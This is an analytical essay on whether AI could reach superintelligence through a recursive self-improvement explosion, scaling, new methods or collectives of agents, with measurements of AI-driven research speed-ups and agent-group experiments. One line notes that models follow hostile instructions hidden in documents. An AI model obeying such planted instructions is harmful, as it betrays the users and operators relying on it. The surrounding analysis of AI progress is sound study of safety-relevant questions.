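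An explosion needs AI both to take over more research tasks and to become more efficient at them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 4,000 more. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the laboratory never has more than 5,000 researchers' worth of labour, while its problems keep getting harder. If AI becomes a million times more efficient but never learns the last tenth of the tasks, progress is limited by how fast 1,000 people can do that tenth. Full automation isn't necessary, though. In the model, people always keep some share of the work, and growth can still explode if that share shrinks fast enough.

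There is no public list of every task in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Using this and the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Just under half of the growth in horizons came from better software and the rest from extra compute, which the model holds fixed.

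Each kind of progress has its own measure of returns, and both have to exceed 1 for growth to explode. The best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so AI seems to be learning new tasks easily fast enough, while its efficiency is growing only just fast enough. To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and growth exploded in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy data about the past. Estimates of efficiency progress, for instance, differ by a factor of ten. Growth exploded in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

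So the best thing to watch may be how quickly it gets cheaper to run an AI of a given ability. New abilities attract far more attention, but the model suggests they are less likely to limit progress. The model leaves out two things that could change this conclusion. It ignores the need for compute to run experiments, which would make an explosion harder. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient at that task, although such an AI might find ideas that no number of weaker researchers would reach.

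### Chips as well as software

A laboratory that runs short of compute can try to get more, and AI might help with that too. The software loop is the fastest of three feedback loops, because a laboratory can use a better program almost at once. In the second loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the third, AI and robots help build more chip factories and the power stations to supply them. Both hardware loops are slow, because it takes years to build a factory or bring a new manufacturing process into use.

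Money connects the feedback loops, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This already happens inside individual companies and doesn't require AI to do any research.

Feedback loops that are too weak to explode separately can explode together. For growth to accelerate, doubling a technology must more than double the amount of progress made in a year. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of software makes software advance 1.62 times as fast and chips 1.32 times as fast, while doubling the quality of chips makes chips advance 1.62 times as fast and software 1.32 times as fast. Doubling only one of them isn't enough. But when both double, each field advances 2.14 times as fast (1.62 × 1.32), and growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues describe the general condition, which Davidson and colleagues worked out for any number of connected technologies. According to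 Chan and colleagues, the same work shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

A shortage of chips might therefore only postpone an explosion. The software loop could run for a year, stall for lack of chips to run experiments, and speed up again when new chip factories opened.

### What the laboratories' records show

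*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) found that, as of November 2025, there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described. El Louadi said that every attempt at self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two, and argued that progress was getting more expensive. Annual spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

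The test scores are weak evidence because they can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models get close to it. The rising cost is better evidence, since a self-sustaining loop wouldn't need ever more money from outside. No AI has yet met the strict definition, which requires it to design and build its own successor without human help. But AI has begun to speed up the work of the people who build it, and this speedup has now been measured.

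METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed estimates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

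METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

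Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Outsiders have little way of telling which explanation is right.

METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, progress without the extra help from AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the change isn't explained by faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, the most obvious alternative.

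Readers cannot check much of this themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. The most important finding for an explosion is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

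Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

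The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI research by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" it.

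Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI does. It divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. By this measure, AI did 1% of the work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic didn't publish the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the totals.

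If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and the staff moved on to the rest, they would get through only about 35% more. AI also helps with the other 74%, which may account for much of the remaining speed-up. The rapid rise in AI's share is more notable, because at 90% the same arithmetic would give a tenfold speed-up.

### What researchers expected

AI researchers were divided about this even before the measurements came out. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI gets very good at programming, then works more independently, and eventually does research. One said that a model that is really good at coding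 "is almost already very good" at research on machine learning.

They disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers had seen more of the newest systems, but they had also chosen to work on them, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the difference. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Many of the 25 were found through papers and workshops on self-improvement, so people who dismiss the subject were probably underrepresented.

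Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. If they are right, outsiders will be late to notice any acceleration. The effect is already visible with Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that adding unreleased models to the data raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### A faster exponential or an explosion

A blog post from Princeton CITP points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without causing a "wealth explosion". If the bank raised the rate to 2%, the balance would double in half the time, but it would still be growing exponentially. For an explosion, the bank would have to keep raising the rate as the balance grew.

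METR's main comparison is between two periods, so it shows only that the rate of progress went up once. If Anthropic's progress is still twice as fast as the old pace in 2028, AI will have given the company a faster exponential. If the speed-up doubles each year, from twofold to fourfold to eightfold, the loop is behaving like an explosion. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but comparing two periods can't show whether it compounds.

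Even a growth rate that keeps rising doesn't necessarily show that growth is feeding on itself. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, and neither company needed to speed up. An index of AI progress could accelerate in the same way if a fast-improving skill gradually came to dominate it.

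A self-sustaining loop has to accelerate even if chips, staff and spending stop growing. No leading laboratory has held these constant, so researchers have to estimate the loop's strength indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch index. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point takes software that is about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI researchers at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

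By that estimate, the loop was speeding up progress but would have run down without more chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the gain per point has been rising. They published it in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues also think the productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably getting close to it. METR's finding that the pace had doubled doesn't contradict either view, because a loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot as long as money and chips keep coming in.

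An acceleration might also come from one part of the work and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if a laboratory's low-level code uses its chips at half their possible speed, AI that rewrites the code can make it at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up while AI made gains like this one, and slow down again once it had made them all. An explosion would have to continue into problems with much more room for improvement, such as the design of the models themselves, where it takes longer to find out whether an idea works.

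The best evidence of an explosion would be AI progress that kept accelerating over several generations of models at a laboratory that had stopped adding chips and staff. No company seems eager to stop adding them voluntarily, but a shortage of electricity or investment might force some to.

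## Can scaling and new methods reach superintelligence without an explosion?

People have driven most AI progress so far by buying more chips and finding better ways to use them. If they kept this up for long enough, they might reach superintelligence before any self-improvement loop exploded, or without one exploding at all. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, each with its own main uncertainty:

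| Route | How it would work | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more compute and data to train larger models | How much ability each increase in scale buys |
| New paradigms | Researchers extend or replace today's methods | When someone will find a better method, and what problems it will bring |
| Collectives | Many human-level systems work together as a superintelligent group | How and when a group becomes more capable than its members |
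| Recursive improvement | AI helps to build better AI, which helps more in turn | Whether the loop explodes, fizzles out or does something in between |

Researchers can pursue these routes at the same time, and progress on one can help another. For example, better algorithms make a large group of AI systems cheaper to run. Researchers will probably also look harder for new methods if scaling stops working. Only the last route requires a feedback loop by definition.

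### Tenfold a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly trends. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend 2.5 times as much money, and better algorithms get the same result from a third of the computation. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so ten billion copies of an AI could run for every copy that runs today.

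Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, has published figures for all three, and its hardware figure is almost identical. According to its *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

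The growth rate of investment depends on which companies are counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Compute spending at the leading developers is growing faster, threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to November headlines in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 2.5 in the estimate lies between the cloud companies' rate and those of the two developers.

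Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in the same month, also gives a growth factor of 2.5 a year, but for the total computing power of all AI chips sold. That figure already includes hardware improvements, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count them twice. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. That is also more than the 3.75 given by multiplying Genewein and colleagues' first two factors, 2.5 for investment and 1.5 for hardware.

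Algorithms are by far the least certain factor, and *Trends in AI* has no figure for them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that put algorithmic progress at about three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold by tracking the models that reached a given level with the least training compute. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026, guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and says his guess might change from day to day.

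Multiplying the lowest Epoch figures together gives growth in effective compute of about fivefold a year, and multiplying the highest gives about three-hundredfold. Tenfold is near the cautious end of that range, as Genewein and colleagues intended.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each one would continue without the others. Ho cites experiments that compared the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient with a small amount of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times that amount. At the scale of a large modern model, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient if the trend held across five orders of magnitude that the experiments didn't cover. Much of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore come from a few old ideas that produce larger gains as training budgets grow, rather than from new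 ideas. If spending levelled off, that progress might slow down too.

### Why ten times the compute isn't ten times the ability

A tenfold rise in effective compute lets developers train and run AI as if they had ten times as many of last year's chips, but the AI's performance may not improve tenfold. Performance often follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same fraction. If that fraction is a fifth, a model that gets 20% of its answers wrong would get 16% wrong with ten times the compute and about 13% wrong with a hundred times.

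Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index fit this pattern. The best score has risen steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while the compute behind it grew exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that gaining one more point requires software to be about 15% more efficient. At that rate, a tenfold increase in efficiency would add 16 or 17 points, which is close to the observed yearly gain.

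Steady growth can still pass any fixed level. Suppose superintelligence began 100 points above today's best score. At 14 points a year, developers would reach it in just over seven years without progress speeding up, using about a million times today's effective compute. But nobody knows the real distance, or whether an index built from today's tests could measure it.

Extra compute also helps much less if the design stays the same. Genewein and colleagues describe intelligence as a kind of search, either for the best explanation of what one has seen or for the best plan. A program that searches through every possibility would in theory improve with every extra chip, but even chess has far too many possible games for this to work. Strong chess programs skip nearly all of them, using built-in or learned assumptions about which moves are worth considering.

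Such assumptions can later become limits. For example, a model that can process only a fixed amount of text at once can't handle a longer argument, however fast its chips are. Today's models do better when they use more compute on a question, but the gains level off fairly soon. Genewein and colleagues conclude that in practice scaling needs occasional new ideas as well as more chips.

Developers can also use the extra compute to run more copies of an existing AI. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling five- to tenfold a year. Even if costs fell only fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. So if individual systems stopped improving at human level, there could soon be enormous numbers of them, and superintelligence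 would depend on whether a group can be much smarter than its members.

### New methods

Today's developers first train a large neural network to predict human-made text, then improve it with selected examples and practice tasks. After that, its internal settings stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this method won't reach even human-level AI without additions. The models don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does, and they still struggle with very long tasks and with decisions in changing surroundings.

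Large research teams are already working on some of the missing pieces. For example, a transformer compares every part of a text with every other part, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. In newer designs such as Mamba, computation grows only in proportion to length. Other researchers are trying to give models a working memory, or an internal model of the world in which to try out plans.

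Genewein and colleagues treat these as extensions of the present approach. A paradigm shift would replace that approach, perhaps with chips that imitate the electrical spikes of neurons or with models that learn by trial and error from the start. They think such shifts are nearly impossible to predict, so no one can extrapolate a growth rate for this route.

The best recent example of a new method is the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The leading score on the Epoch index rose by about 6 points a year before these models appeared, and has risen by 14 points a year since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several changes happened within a few months, so the new method may not explain all of the speed-up.

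The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI still contributed little to AI research. Progress can therefore speed up sharply because people had a good idea, without any runaway loop. Someone who saw only the index might have mistaken the speed-up for the start of an explosion.

Superintelligence may require an idea that is too hard for human researchers to find but not for an AI they can build. If so, people would need AI that does research to reach superintelligence. Nobody has shown that such an idea exists, and it would be hard to show, since people can't describe an idea they are unable to have.

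### Takeoff without a jump

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would probably transform the world gradually before it became superintelligent. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If that version is nearly as useful, it will already have changed the economy by the time the better one arrives. The same applies to the version before it, and so on back to AI that is only mildly useful.

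People who expect a sudden takeoff often point to evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet humans alone build rockets. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a small change in what it selected for could make a huge difference to that ability. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, which leaves fewer large, easy gains for one project to find suddenly.

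This argument is good if a slightly worse AI is nearly as useful. Sometimes it wouldn't be, just as a bridge that is 95% complete carries no traffic. AI research may have a similar threshold, perhaps at the point where a system can do the whole job without waiting for people. The twofold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic fits Christiano's view better, because AI was already very useful while people still directed most of the work. But there could be a threshold at a higher level of capability.

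Christiano also proposed a test, quoted by the research project AI Impacts, that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, so a takeoff could be slow by Christiano's test but moderate in Bostrom's terms.

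*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy grows like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

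Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would be enough to complete the doubling. This makes it a slow takeoff, even though annual growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI's output grew fivefold a year instead, the economy would grow by only a third in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

Tom Davidson's forecast is similarly abrupt. He expects AI to go from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's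 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The test measures economic output, which can rise gradually whether people or machines make the progress. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. His argument therefore doesn't show that superintelligence can arrive without one, but it gives a reason to expect very powerful AI before an explosion is far advanced.

### What could stop scaling

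Developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade. They can't simply replace it with their models' output, because training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Genewein and colleagues suggest letting a model use a lot of compute on each problem and training the next version on the improved answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go in much this way by playing against itself. Developers can also generate data in simulated environments. Compute can therefore make up for some of the missing data, most effectively where a program can check the answer or simulate what happens next.

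Money may also run short. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

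They would then depend on the growth of the whole industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, total spending would have to more than double every year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster. Electricity and construction also add delays. A gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build.

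Progress could continue even if spending levelled off. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, so the ten-billion-fold increase would take about fifteen years instead of ten. It would take longer if the gains from algorithms depend on growing budgets, as the transformer experiments suggest.

Another possibility is that neural networks of today's kind can't reach superintelligence at any scale. They make things up, follow hostile instructions hidden in a document, and often estimate their own uncertainty poorly. Genewein and colleagues reply that these faults have become less severe as developers added further training, tools and ways to look things up. The theory of ideal prediction behind AIXI also gives some reason to think a large enough network could keep getting more intelligent. But they compare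 that theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

It is harder to know what to make of Lerchner's suggestion that models trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. One way to make the question more precise is to borrow three levels of creativity from the philosopher Margaret Boden:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does.
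- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules or style.
- Transformative creativity produces a new way of thinking, as quantum theory did.

In 2016 AlphaGo played a move that astonished experts, but it was working within the existing rules of Go. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI's achievements so far belong mainly to the first two levels. Demis Hassabis has proposed testing for the third level by asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

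One approach is to have AI learn from raw measurements and from its own actions instead of mainly from human descriptions. It might then form its own concepts, but it could test them only as fast as experiments allow.

An explosion might not overcome this obstacle. An AI that can't form new concepts can't easily supply them to its successor, and it has to wait for experiments just as a human researcher does. A barrier to scaling makes an explosion necessary for superintelligence only if self-improving AI could overcome it and human researchers couldn't.

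### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

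In September, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about a hundred years of uninterrupted work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is partly about who had the central idea, so it affects how much creativity the AI can be credited with.

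Solving problems that generations of mathematicians couldn't solve is superhuman work, even with some human guidance, and it happened without the kind of explosion Good described. Even at Anthropic, where AI had sped up research considerably, people led most of the work.

The results are also better evidence of general ability than AlphaGo's victories were. AlphaGo could only play Go, while Claude also writes software and answers medical questions. Mathematics contains a wide variety of problems, and mathematicians, unlike Go players, have no list of legal moves to choose from.

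But they don't show that the same models are superhuman at everything else, or soon will be. An AI can try a vast number of approaches to a proof and use an automatic check to discard the failures, which few other kinds of work allow. Passing the check also doesn't show whether a proof came from a new way of thinking or an enormous combination of old ones, so the question about concepts remains open.

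The gaps show up even between technical subjects. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on a mathematical version of the capabilities index. On the software engineering version it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In November, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its staff's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the main index. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

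People who expect steady progress to be enough see these gaps as temporary and think other abilities will follow mathematics as developers find ways to train them. They may be right, but we can't judge from the best mathematical results how long that will take. We would learn more from how fast models improve at work where they are still mediocre and nobody can quickly check the answer.

### If AI's help stopped growing

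Someone could object that every route now involves self-improvement, because AI already helps to build AI. Programs search for better network designs, tune the settings of training runs and help engineers lay out chips. According to Epoch AI, contributors to the coding tool Codex at OpenAI completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. Even a developer who only wants to scale up will use such tools.

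The loop exists, as the objection says, but it may not be necessary for reaching superintelligence. One way to find out would be to hold AI's contribution to research constant by limiting every laboratory, from tomorrow, to the AI research tools it has now and no more copies of them than it runs now. Laboratories could still hire people, buy chips, train larger models and sell them to customers. If they still reached superintelligence, the loop would not be necessary.

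Keeping AI's help constant makes more sense than removing it. Programmers would otherwise lose tools they rely on every day, and research would slow down for reasons that have little to do with an explosion. A constant amount of help can make research faster, but it can't cause each advance in AI to speed up the next.

In the invented example, superintelligence is 100 index points away. If AI's help stayed constant and developers made 14 points of progress a year, they would reach it in about seven years. If growing help from AI doubled the pace every year, to 28 points and then 56, they would reach it in just over three. The feedback loop would shorten the time by about four years, but developers wouldn't need it to reach superintelligence.

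Holding AI's help constant would matter more if other resources ran short. If spending on chips levelled off after four years and progress slowed to 9 points a year, developers would need about nine years in all. They would also have to keep hiring more people as ideas got harder to find. Training new researchers takes years, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work.

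If progress stopped after 60 points because people couldn't find the next idea, growing help from AI would be necessary, but an explosion still might not be. AI's contribution could grow slowly, with each improvement leading to a smaller one, and still be enough to find the missing idea.

The answer also depends on what counts as help. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, but people designed the training method and the program didn't change it, so this looks more like practice than research. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless count training on AI-generated data as a kind of recursive improvement. If the rules allowed a model to practise in this way, that would be a good way to deal with the shortage of text. With only data from today's models, the shortage would be much more serious and scaling would be more likely to stall.

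Companies won't stop improving their research tools for an experiment, but a laboratory could ask one team to keep using last year's AI while its other teams used the newest models, and compare their results over several years. If the first team kept making progress, but more slowly, that would suggest that growing help from AI mainly saves time. If its progress stopped while the others' continued, the team would probably have reached problems that people couldn't solve without better AI.

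## Can many ordinary systems together form a superintelligence?

If AI stopped improving at about human level, its developers could still run many copies of it. Together, the copies might form a collective superintelligence, one of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom describes. This is a group that performs at a superintelligent level though no member does. Copying software is easy, so the hard part is getting the copies to achieve more together than one could by working longer.

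### How a group gets ahead of its members

A group can do several things at once, but this speeds up only the parts of a job that don't depend on each other. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own) reviewing a program. They can divide 80% of the work among themselves, and coordination wastes a fifth of their capacity. Four agents then finish 2.2 times as fast as one, and sixteen 3.8 times as fast. No number of agents can finish more than five times as fast as one, because the other 20% of the work has to happen in sequence.

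Specialization can add far more. In Adam Smith's pin factory, ten workers who each did one or two steps made about 48,000 pins a day, while a worker alone might not have made twenty. A group can also store more knowledge than any member has. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

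Coordination uses up some of these gains. People exchange information slowly, so large organizations usually pass it through layers of managers, and some of it gets lost. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would make many of those layers unnecessary. A company could also copy an AI along with everything it had learned on the job. If one AI became an excellent tax adviser, the company could run a thousand copies in April and pause most of them in May. Copies with the same design can pool what they learn in a single update, while a human firm has to train every adviser separately and loses what each one knows when they retire.

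The drawback is that copies are alike. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and nobody has established how much of this benefit copies can get from different instructions and experiences.

### Services, markets and societies

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superintelligence could be a large set of AI services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and together they would cover practically everything people wanted done. People could in principle build all these services themselves, so this form of superintelligence doesn't strictly require self-improvement. But Drexler expected some of the services to develop new ones, which would be recursive improvement spread over many separate tools, much as in Hanson's economy.

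Nenad Tomašev and colleagues have studied economies in which AI agents trade with one another. Genewein and colleagues describe how prices and auctions would coordinate vast numbers of these agents, each responding to local incentives. For example, an agent stuck on a chemistry problem could offer payment for a solution, and a better-trained agent could bid for the work without knowing what the result was for. The economy might then solve problems that no participant understood. This doesn't require self-improvement either, because trade can make better use of abilities the agents already have. A feedback loop would begin if the agents spent their profits on building better agents.

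Evans and colleagues argue in *Science* that intelligence has always been social. They attribute earlier "intelligence explosions" to new kinds of group rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than their members could. They argue that the next explosion will come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can split into copies, share out a problem and recombine the results. They find something similar inside single reasoning models, which produce what looks like a debate between different points of view and became more accurate when that debate was strengthened.

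An explosion in this sense is the appearance of a more capable kind of group. It needn't reinforce itself or accelerate, so when Evans and colleagues write that the explosion "is already here", they don't mean the runaway process that Good described. Their history is also selective, since it includes only groups that worked. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects to this kind of argument because groups can also be collectively stupid.

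### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result so far from a large group of agents is OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

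Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them this solution, and used a coding tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

Work on the Navier–Stokes problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its chosen problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions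 of dollars".

It is hard to tell how much the size of the group mattered, because OpenAI gave no comparison with one agent, or with a hundred, working on the same problem. The members weren't exactly ordinary, since the company described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. People also did some of the coordinating. Scientific American reported that the approach came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which is a separate matter from the dispute with Buckmaster over credit.

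### What extra agents buy

In controlled experiments reported in *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of identical agents six hours to rebuild five large programs from scratch, with no manager and no internet. A single agent's programs passed 19% of the tests on average. Eight agents reached 21%, 32 reached 27%, and 128 reached 29%. On one of the five, a document converter, the researchers also tried 1,024 agents, whose program passed 55% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 34% for one.

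The agents also organized themselves. In the largest group, several specialized in merging other agents' work, and a worker with finished code would contact a few of them and hand it to the first that answered. But every group had the same amount of time, so a group of 1,024 could use about a thousand times as much computing as one agent, and it passed only 1.6 times as many tests.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists, all running the same model. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the company scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. Across their benchmarks, though, a single agent that produced as many tokens as the company recovered about four-fifths of the company's advantage. The company mainly gained speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time. Cooperation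 also took training, as two other models did worse as companies than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks each.

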